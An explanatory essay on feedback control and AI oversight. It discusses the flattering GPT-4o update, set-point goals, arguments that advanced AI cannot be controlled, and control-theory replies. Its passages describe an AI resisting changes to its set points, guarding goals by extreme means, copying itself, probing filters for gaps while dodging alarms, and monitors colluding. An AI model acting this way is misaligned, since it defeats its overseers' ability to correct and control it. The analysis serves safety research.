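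AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal, always work in a loop of this kind. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the software around the model, called the harness, as the controller. The harness selects the information the model receives at each step, checks the results of the model's actions and stores information for later steps. The model has no memory of earlier steps except what the harness gives it. An agent's reliability over a long task therefore depends partly on two things that feedback from human raters during training does not control: how quickly useful information drops out of the model's input, and how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model.

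Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, and dropping each after a set period unless someone shows that it still tracks what it should. That would help the platform only if one of the measures tracked the harm, such as how hostile users had become.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

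OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including how it used memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The following scores, invented for illustration, show how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan.

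| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Once ratings count for more than about 43%, training pushes the model toward the flattering answer instead of away from it, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

Before release, the update looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

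The trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same sensor as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. If people reward flattery, a model trained to please them will do well in such a trial. The expert testers provided a more independent check, and OpenAI later said it had been wrong to overrule them.

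OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole correction took only about five days, probably because flattery is easy to notice in ordinary conversations and the old version was still available, whereas a fault that users liked and nobody else could see would have lasted longer.

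In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it takes longer to collect, which adds delay to the feedback loop. OpenAI also promised to block releases based on testers' judgments, even when the metrics look good. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

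### Set points instead of maximising

Living bodies rarely maximise anything. They keep temperature, water and salt within limits, and too much is as dangerous as too little. This is called homeostasis, and Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a 2025 LessWrong post, that AI systems should have goals of the same kind. Each goal would have a set point, and the AI would try to minimise

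loss = w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …

where x is the present level of each quantity, s is its set point and w is its importance.

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. If it maximised the total, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. Under the squared loss, with both weights set to 1, having only food gives a loss of 200, while having 10 of each gives a loss of zero. Squaring also directs effort to the greatest need. An agent with 8 units of food and no water reduces its loss by 19 by finding a unit of water, but by only 3 by finding a unit of food. Pihlakas argues that the agent can rest once every quantity is at its set point, while a maximiser always has more to do.

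If an agent can't reach one of its set points, that goal will stay furthest from its target and may take up all the agent's effort. An agent that always attends to its greatest need may also waste time going back and forth between food and water.

The idea has a longer history in models of animal behaviour. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a 2011 model by Keramati and Gutkin in which an animal tries to reduce its "drive", the distance between its internal state and the set point. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the reward at each moment is the rate at which drive is falling, so an animal gains reward by eating when hungry and loses it by overeating. The paper proves that maximising this reward over time, with later rewards counting for less, is the same as keeping drive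 low.

An agent with set points is therefore still a maximiser in the mathematical sense, but its objective has a highest possible value, which it reaches when every quantity is at its set point. The objective also depends on good sensors, as RLHF does. An agent that held users' ratings at a target of 80% would have less reason to flatter than one that maximised them, but it would still flatter if honest answers earned only 60%.

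### Can language models keep a balance?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, can follow such goals over long runs. The tasks were to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep one quantity near a set point, keep several quantities near their set points, and balance goals that have no upper limit but bring diminishing returns. The models received plain feedback on every goal in ten trials of 100 steps each.

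The models often behaved well for many steps and clearly understood the task. Then they drifted, for example by pushing a quantity ever further above its set point or by pursuing one goal and neglecting the others. Some runs stayed on target throughout, but a model that had drifted usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models seem balanced on the surface but resemble runaway optimisers underneath, and that their failures are too systematic to be mere confusion.

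Imitation might explain the results just as well as a hidden tendency to maximise. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, and in a long run much of that input records their own actions. A model that has raised a quantity three times may therefore raise it again. Some of the failures in *BioBlue* were oscillations in which a model seemed to copy its own earlier actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes similar evidence from a simulated stock-trading experiment, in which Arike and colleagues (2025) found that pattern-matching was the main reason agents drifted from their goals.

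The two explanations call for different remedies. A controller can keep one quantity near a set point without remembering past actions, as a thermostat does. If the harness gave the model only the current readings and the set points, imitation should stop, but a tendency to maximise should remain. The results come from small models that are now well behind the best. The researchers also gave the models their goals as instructions, so the benchmark doesn't test what would happen if developers trained a model to minimise the loss above.

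### Guarding a set point at any cost

A commenter on Pihlakas's post objected that a limited goal doesn't limit the effort an AI will put into it. Suppose an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and they are already there. It can still make them more likely to stay there. If its loss is the square of the shortfall, and there is one chance in 10,000 that a thief will take them all, the expected loss is 100² ÷ 10,000, or 1. A fortress that cuts the chance to one in a million reduces the expected loss to 0.01, so the AI has a reason to build it. Squaring strengthens this reason because it makes rare but large deviations count heavily.

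The commenter added that making the AI "lazy" (averse to effort) might not help, because it could copy its own program without the laziness and let the copy do the work.

Pihlakas accepted that this could happen, and replied that set points are necessary for safety but not sufficient. An AI should have many goals, and building a fortress would disturb some of them. In the example, if building it moved another equally weighted quantity 2 units from its set point, the loss would rise by 4, far more than the 0.99 that the fortress removes. Pihlakas added that whoever ordered the paperclips will probably take them away, so the AI needn't guard them forever.

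The reply works only for harms the designer has included in the loss with enough weight. If the loss omits something the fortress damages, it gives the AI no reason to hold back, which is Wiener's problem of literal purposes again. A time limit removes the reason to guard the paperclips after delivery, but the AI could still go to extremes to ensure delivery. Another commenter liked the design for agents with roughly human abilities that can't make many copies of themselves, which is a more modest claim than the post's title.

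Pihlakas also expects such agents to accept correction, because an agent that has reached its set points has little reason to stop people from giving it new ones. This doesn't follow from the loss function. If the set point is 100 paperclips and people want to change it to 50, the agent can foresee ending up with 50 paperclips, a loss of 2,500 under its current set point. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, unless its goal is to follow whatever set point people currently choose, in which case it may have a reason to influence their choice. Pihlakas wants agents that neither resist such changes nor bring them about, but acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

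## 2020–2026: arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled, and the replies

Even an AI that accepts correction is safe only if people notice when it needs correcting and can act in time. Several writers argue that people could never do both with sufficiently advanced AI. Some cite the theorems of Ashby and his successors, and others rely on the simpler idea that a slow controller can't keep up with a fast plant.

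### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made his case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and expanded it in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It has four premises:

1. AI safety research assumes that people can control highly capable AI, but nobody has proved it.
2. The case to plan for is the worst one, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that keeps improving itself. People will eventually face it and will get only one chance.
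3. When humanity's survival is at stake, partial safety is not enough.
4. Known limits from several fields show that nobody can fully control such a system.

Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem has no solution, and that the best people can hope for is "safer" AI.

His evidence for the fourth premise includes Ashby's law, the good-regulator theorem and information limits on control, but none of these establishes it. Under Ashby's law, one response can deal with many disturbances, and under the good-regulator theorem, even a constant response counts as a model. The Touchette–Lloyd bound limits what a controller can do with a given amount of information, but doesn't show that overseers have too little. If someone measured the quantities involved, Ashby's law and the bound could show that a particular group of overseers will fail, but not that every possible group will.

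The first premise is a fair complaint, but the lack of a proof that a problem is solvable does not show that it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, who pointed out that the claim that safe AI is impossible covers every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise. If full control means zero risk, the conclusion holds for almost any technology, since no bridge or aircraft is perfectly safe. Yampolskiy answers that "partial safety" has no meaning when the possible loss is existential. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than a one-in-ten chance, and the size of the risk may depend on what developers do.

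### Can human attention keep up?

An argument published on LessWrong applies Ashby's law to human attention. It generously assumes that the AI is truthful, recognises every potential problem, and asks a team of people whenever it is unsure. But people can think only so fast, while the system keeps growing. The argument allows four outcomes.

| What happens to the variety of decisions | Result |
|---|---|
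| It outgrows what people can handle | People lose control, even though the AI wants them to keep it |
| It grows, and people enhance their own minds to match | People keep up |
| The number of important decisions per day stays roughly constant | People keep control |
| It has a ceiling, because people have to explain what they want only once | Monitoring becomes unnecessary |

In the fourth case, the explanation might be short, or it might contain as much information as a simulated human brain. If it contains that much, the AI might have to simulate people and consult them.

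The argument uses a sound version of Ashby's law, in which requisite variety is the smallest number of responses that can deal acceptably with every disturbance. That number need not grow with the system. The post describes the third outcome as extremely lucky, but people can help bring it about by writing rules. Suppose the AI asks 100 questions a day, and the number doubles every month. After six months it asks 6,400 a day. If standing rules settle 99% of them, 64 reach a person. A month later, if the rules still settle 99%, 128 reach a person. To keep that number steady, the share of questions that the rules don't settle has to halve every month. Whether that is possible depends on how closely new questions resemble old ones, which Ashby's law does not determine.

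### Ellen and Landry on self-sufficient machinery

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that control would fail even if the AI tried to control itself. The argument is about machinery that learns, and that makes and repairs its own parts without human help:

1. All control works through a loop that detects effects, models them, compares them with a standard and corrects them.
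2. The machinery would affect the world in far more ways than any such loop could track.
3. Some of the uncorrected effects would help the parts that caused them to last or multiply, so those parts would become more common, as in natural selection.
4. Machine parts need different conditions from people. Melting silicon for chips, for example, takes more than 1,400°C.

The conclusion is that the machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

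The second premise is true of every controller and is usually harmless. A thermostat works without tracking individual air molecules because their movements average out. For the argument to hold, uncorrected effects must build up, become lethal and go unnoticed until it is too late. Heat is a poor example because people can measure it easily. Ellen grants this and points to countless other conditions that people need, but doesn't estimate how many would go wrong unnoticed.

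The third premise is more worrying. A correction system removes the harmful variants it detects and leaves the ones it misses, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. The controlled system can therefore become better at evading correction without anyone intending it. This is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but it doesn't prove that they must always fail.

One critic objected that an AI with the right aims would foresee the danger and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Ellen replied that the AI would also need a control loop to act on those aims in the outside world, and that this loop would have the same limits. That is correct, but every working controller also has limits. Ellen says the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary, but the argument includes no measurement of either.

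### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, imagines a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the company's speed. A year at the company takes about a week for the executive. Nearly 17 days pass there while the executive sleeps for eight hours, and staff wait 50 hours for a decision that takes the executive one hour.

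Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retold the story in issue 435 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025), and called the analogy "quite persuasive". In his telling, the staff mean well but find ways to get around the executive so that the company can run at its own pace.

Aguirre's argument has three premises. First, controlling a superintelligence would put people in conflict with something faster and more capable than they are. Second, even if it shared their aims, the gap in speed and complexity would make human control impossible or meaningless. Third, competition pushes companies to hand decisions over to AI. He concludes that advanced AI will absorb power from people instead of giving it to them.

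Aguirre calls control meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. The difference in speed affects some of these abilities more than others. The slow executive can't follow or override thousands of decisions. A spending limit still works, because the bank's computers enforce it while the executive sleeps. Shutting the company down takes only one decision, but the executive has to find out in time that it is necessary, which was Wiener's concern in 1960.

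Aguirre does not claim that control is strictly impossible. He thinks people might be able to control AI systems if developers formally verified them and extended them gradually, though developers would have to reverse current practice almost completely.

Other arguments reach similar conclusions without assuming a misaligned AI. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could keep formal authority but lose real influence through ordinary competition. *The Veto Variable* itself reaches the same conclusion by treating a human override as a setback to an agent's plans, whatever its goal. Even an agent that correctly pursues human welfare then has a reason to make overrides rarer, and it could do this while believing that it was helping.

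### What control theory shows about speed

A delay does the most damage when errors grow by themselves. Suppose that in the heating loop from the first section, each error grows by a factor a at every step if nobody corrects it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

If uncorrected errors grow by a factor of a at each step, a loop without delay is stable when the correction strength k is between a − 1 and a + 1. With a delay of one step, k must be between a − 1 and 1, so no value works if errors double at every step. With a delay of d steps, a stabilising k exists only if a is below 1 + 1/d. If the delay is ten steps, no fixed correction strength can stabilise errors that grow by 10% a step.

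A cleverer controller can do better by predicting the effect of corrections it has already made. But Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove a limit that applies to any controller in their linear model. If errors grow at rate p and the controller reacts after a delay τ, there is some frequency at which the loop amplifies errors in the sensor by at least

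exp(pτ)

This is also the factor by which an uncorrected error grows during the delay. The proof uses the fact that the loop can stop an error growing as exp(pt) only if its response at that growth rate is exactly 1. The delay multiplies this response by exp(−pτ), so the rest of the loop must supply a factor of exp(pτ). A theorem about complex functions then implies that the response is at least exp(pτ) at some ordinary frequency.

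For a light stick balanced on the hand, with its weight at the top, p is √(g/L), where L is the stick's length and g is the strength of gravity. A typical human reaction delay in this task is 0.3 seconds. The last column shows what would happen if people reacted twice as fast.

| Length of stick | Time for a lean to double | Factor with a 0.3 s delay | Factor with a 0.15 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
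| 1 m | 0.22 s | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 cm | 0.16 s | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 cm | 0.11 s | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 cm | 0.07 s | 20 | 4.4 |

If the eye misjudges the position of the top by a millimetre, the one-metre stick can sway by at least 2.6 millimetres at the worst frequency, and the ten-centimetre stick by 20 millimetres. For a stick of even thickness, L is two thirds of the real length, so the stick has to be 1.5 metres long to match the first row.

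Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar is hardly more difficult to balance than a light stick, though it is more tiring to hold. Where the person looks matters much more than the weight. Someone who watches the middle of the one-metre stick instead of the top faces a factor of about 15, because the middle can seem still while the stick is swinging. Similarly, overseers who measure the wrong thing could lose more than they would gain by reacting faster.

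### Has anyone measured the growth rate or the delay?

Nobody seems to have measured p for an AI system, or even agreed which error it would describe. OpenAI took about five days to correct the flattering version of GPT-4o, and about two months passed before anyone detected and reported the false police tip. But neither error grew by itself, as the stick's does. A model that flatters users at a constant rate does five times as much harm in five days as in one. If a program copied itself and the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 32 times as many after five days, and the growth would continue until no computers were left to run more copies.

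An AI could also set off self-reinforcing growth by improving itself, or by earning money and spending it on ways to earn more. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid self-reinforcing progress in AI would force society to make major decisions faster than its institutions are designed to, with no time for slow trial and error.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) predicts a slower process, because learning about the physical world requires experiments, and major breakthroughs take months or years however intelligent the experimenter is. In its simulation, making agents wait for authorisation reduced the advantage of intelligence, and the most intelligent agents lost the most because they had previously wasted little time. This result has not been measured in real systems, and the delays help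 only if agents can't get around them. Agents could also copy software or steal data without physical experiments.

Since the limit depends only on the product pτ, halving the growth rate helps as much as halving the delay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel (2026) reports this proposal, and doubts it, in the essay *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. If more capable models produce faster-growing errors, slower improvement would give people time to shorten their delays. But nobody can calculate how much improvement would need to slow without figures for p and τ.

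### Controlling only the outcomes that matter

The most direct reply to the arguments from complexity is that people don't have to control everything an AI does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that effective control doesn't require anyone to approve every action. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can reduce the load on supervisors. Chin and colleagues add that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a shopkeeper who can't follow an AI's stock orders may still control whether the shop stays in business.

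This answers any version of the variety argument that only counts an AI's decisions, but it is less convincing once people depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation might keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. In Ashby's terms, dependence shrinks the set of acceptable outcomes. As long as a hospital can manage without its AI, it can respond to almost any fault by switching the AI off. If the AI runs the drug supply, switching it off may kill patients, so the hospital needs different responses for different faults.

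### Fast controllers under slow human goals

People combine slow planning with fast reflexes. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, using a driving game based on mountain biking. Players steered along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. When they faced bends and bumps together, their error was roughly the sum of their errors with each alone, which suggests that planning and reflexes can work as separate layers.

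In the researchers' model, the worst error in each layer is

max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

where R is the number of bits the layer can send per step, and T is its delay minus any advance warning. The unit is the largest disturbance possible in one step. Suppose the planning layer has a delay of four steps and sends 6 bits, while the reflex has a delay of one step and sends 2 bits. If the rider can see the trail four steps ahead, planning leaves an error of only 0.02 on the bends. The reflex leaves 1.33 on the bumps, for a total of 1.35. If the planning layer had to deal with the bumps too, without warning, the total would be about 4.03.

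A slow person can therefore set the direction while a fast mechanism handles the details. An AI company does something similar when people write the rules for an automatic filter that checks every command. This is a good reply to Aguirre's analogy, because the slow executive could also use fast controllers.

However, the mountain biker has two advantages that overseers may lack. The first is a view of the trail ahead, whereas people may get no warning of a new AI ability. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, note that delay would do little harm without uncertainty, but in practice there is always some. The second advantage is that errors in the biking model don't grow by themselves, so a delay of four steps adds only four units of error. If errors doubled at every step, each would be 16 times as large after the same delay.

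The fast layer also has to follow the goals that people set. A spinal reflex or a simple software rule has no aims of its own, but a fast AI that judges what counts as harm may have learned the wrong standard, which it would then apply at high speed.

### Can people trust the amplifier?

Ashby showed how a person can achieve far more regulation by designing a machine to do it than by regulating directly. People could similarly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. The obvious objection is that they must then be able to trust the overseers.

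If one AI monitor misses one dangerous action in 100, adding a second that fails independently would reduce the rate to one in 10,000. Adding a copy with the same blind spots would leave it at one in 100. If the monitors share an aim that conflicts with people's, they might let through exactly the actions that matter most. Amplification can still be useful, because a monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks, and people can test it on cases where they know the answer. But the evidence has to cover how the monitors fail together as well as how often each fails alone.

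People also direct organisations that they can't follow in detail, which shows that control doesn't require complete understanding. Shareholders don't read a company's emails, and voters don't check a ministry's accounts. But employees work at about the same speed as their managers, need their salaries and fear prosecution. They also have different interests, so one may report another, and auditors can be as clever as the people they audit. Thousands of copies of one AI model might not be limited in any of these ways. However, developers can test the same model thousands of times, record everything it does and restore an earlier version, none of which a company can do with its staff.

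### When an opponent chooses the disturbances

Yampolskiy quotes an engineer, Chong, who described the AI problem as "one of controlling controllers" and thought it similar in principle to textbook problems. The most important difference is that an AI that wanted to escape control would choose whichever disturbance its overseers were least able to counter, whereas a disturbance such as a draught in a heated room isn't chosen to defeat the thermostat.

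Suppose a filter blocks 999 of 1,000 ways to leak data. An agent that picks one at random will succeed one time in 1,000, but an agent that tries them one after another will eventually find the one that works. Engineers who design for the worst case have the same difficulty, because their guarantees assume a limit on the disturbance, and an opponent will look for an action outside that limit.

Searching for a gap can expose the agent, though. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm that stops the agent, its chance of finding the gap first is only about 10%. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of triggering the alarm, that chance falls to about 1%. Noticing failed attempts therefore helps overseers a great deal, unless the agent can study a copy of the filter in private or work out the gap without making any attempts.

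### Errors that nobody survives

Feedback corrects errors after they occur, but nobody would be left to correct an error that caused human extinction. This is the strongest part of Yampolskiy's argument, and making a controller's responses faster or more varied doesn't resolve it.

Past success gives limited reassurance. If 1,000 independent trials pass without a disaster, the chance of one is below about 0.3% per trial, with 95% confidence. If the chance were 0.3%, another 1,000 trials would bring three disasters on average. The calculation also assumes that later trials resemble earlier ones. That assumption would fail for an AI that behaved well until it could win a conflict, because it would pass every trial before then.

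Yampolskiy accepts that people may get several attempts at easier control problems, even if they get only one at the hardest. The reply to him depends on how much people can learn from those attempts. Near misses are useful warnings when small failures have the same causes as large ones, and people can learn from them if they increase an AI's powers gradually and keep each step reversible. If a failure would come without warning, people have to rely on feedforward, which requires a much better model of the AI.

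Giving AI systems control of society could itself be irreversible. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asks whether the leading companies have any other plan for superintelligence. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build it. He is judging only the plans proposed so far and would welcome a better one.
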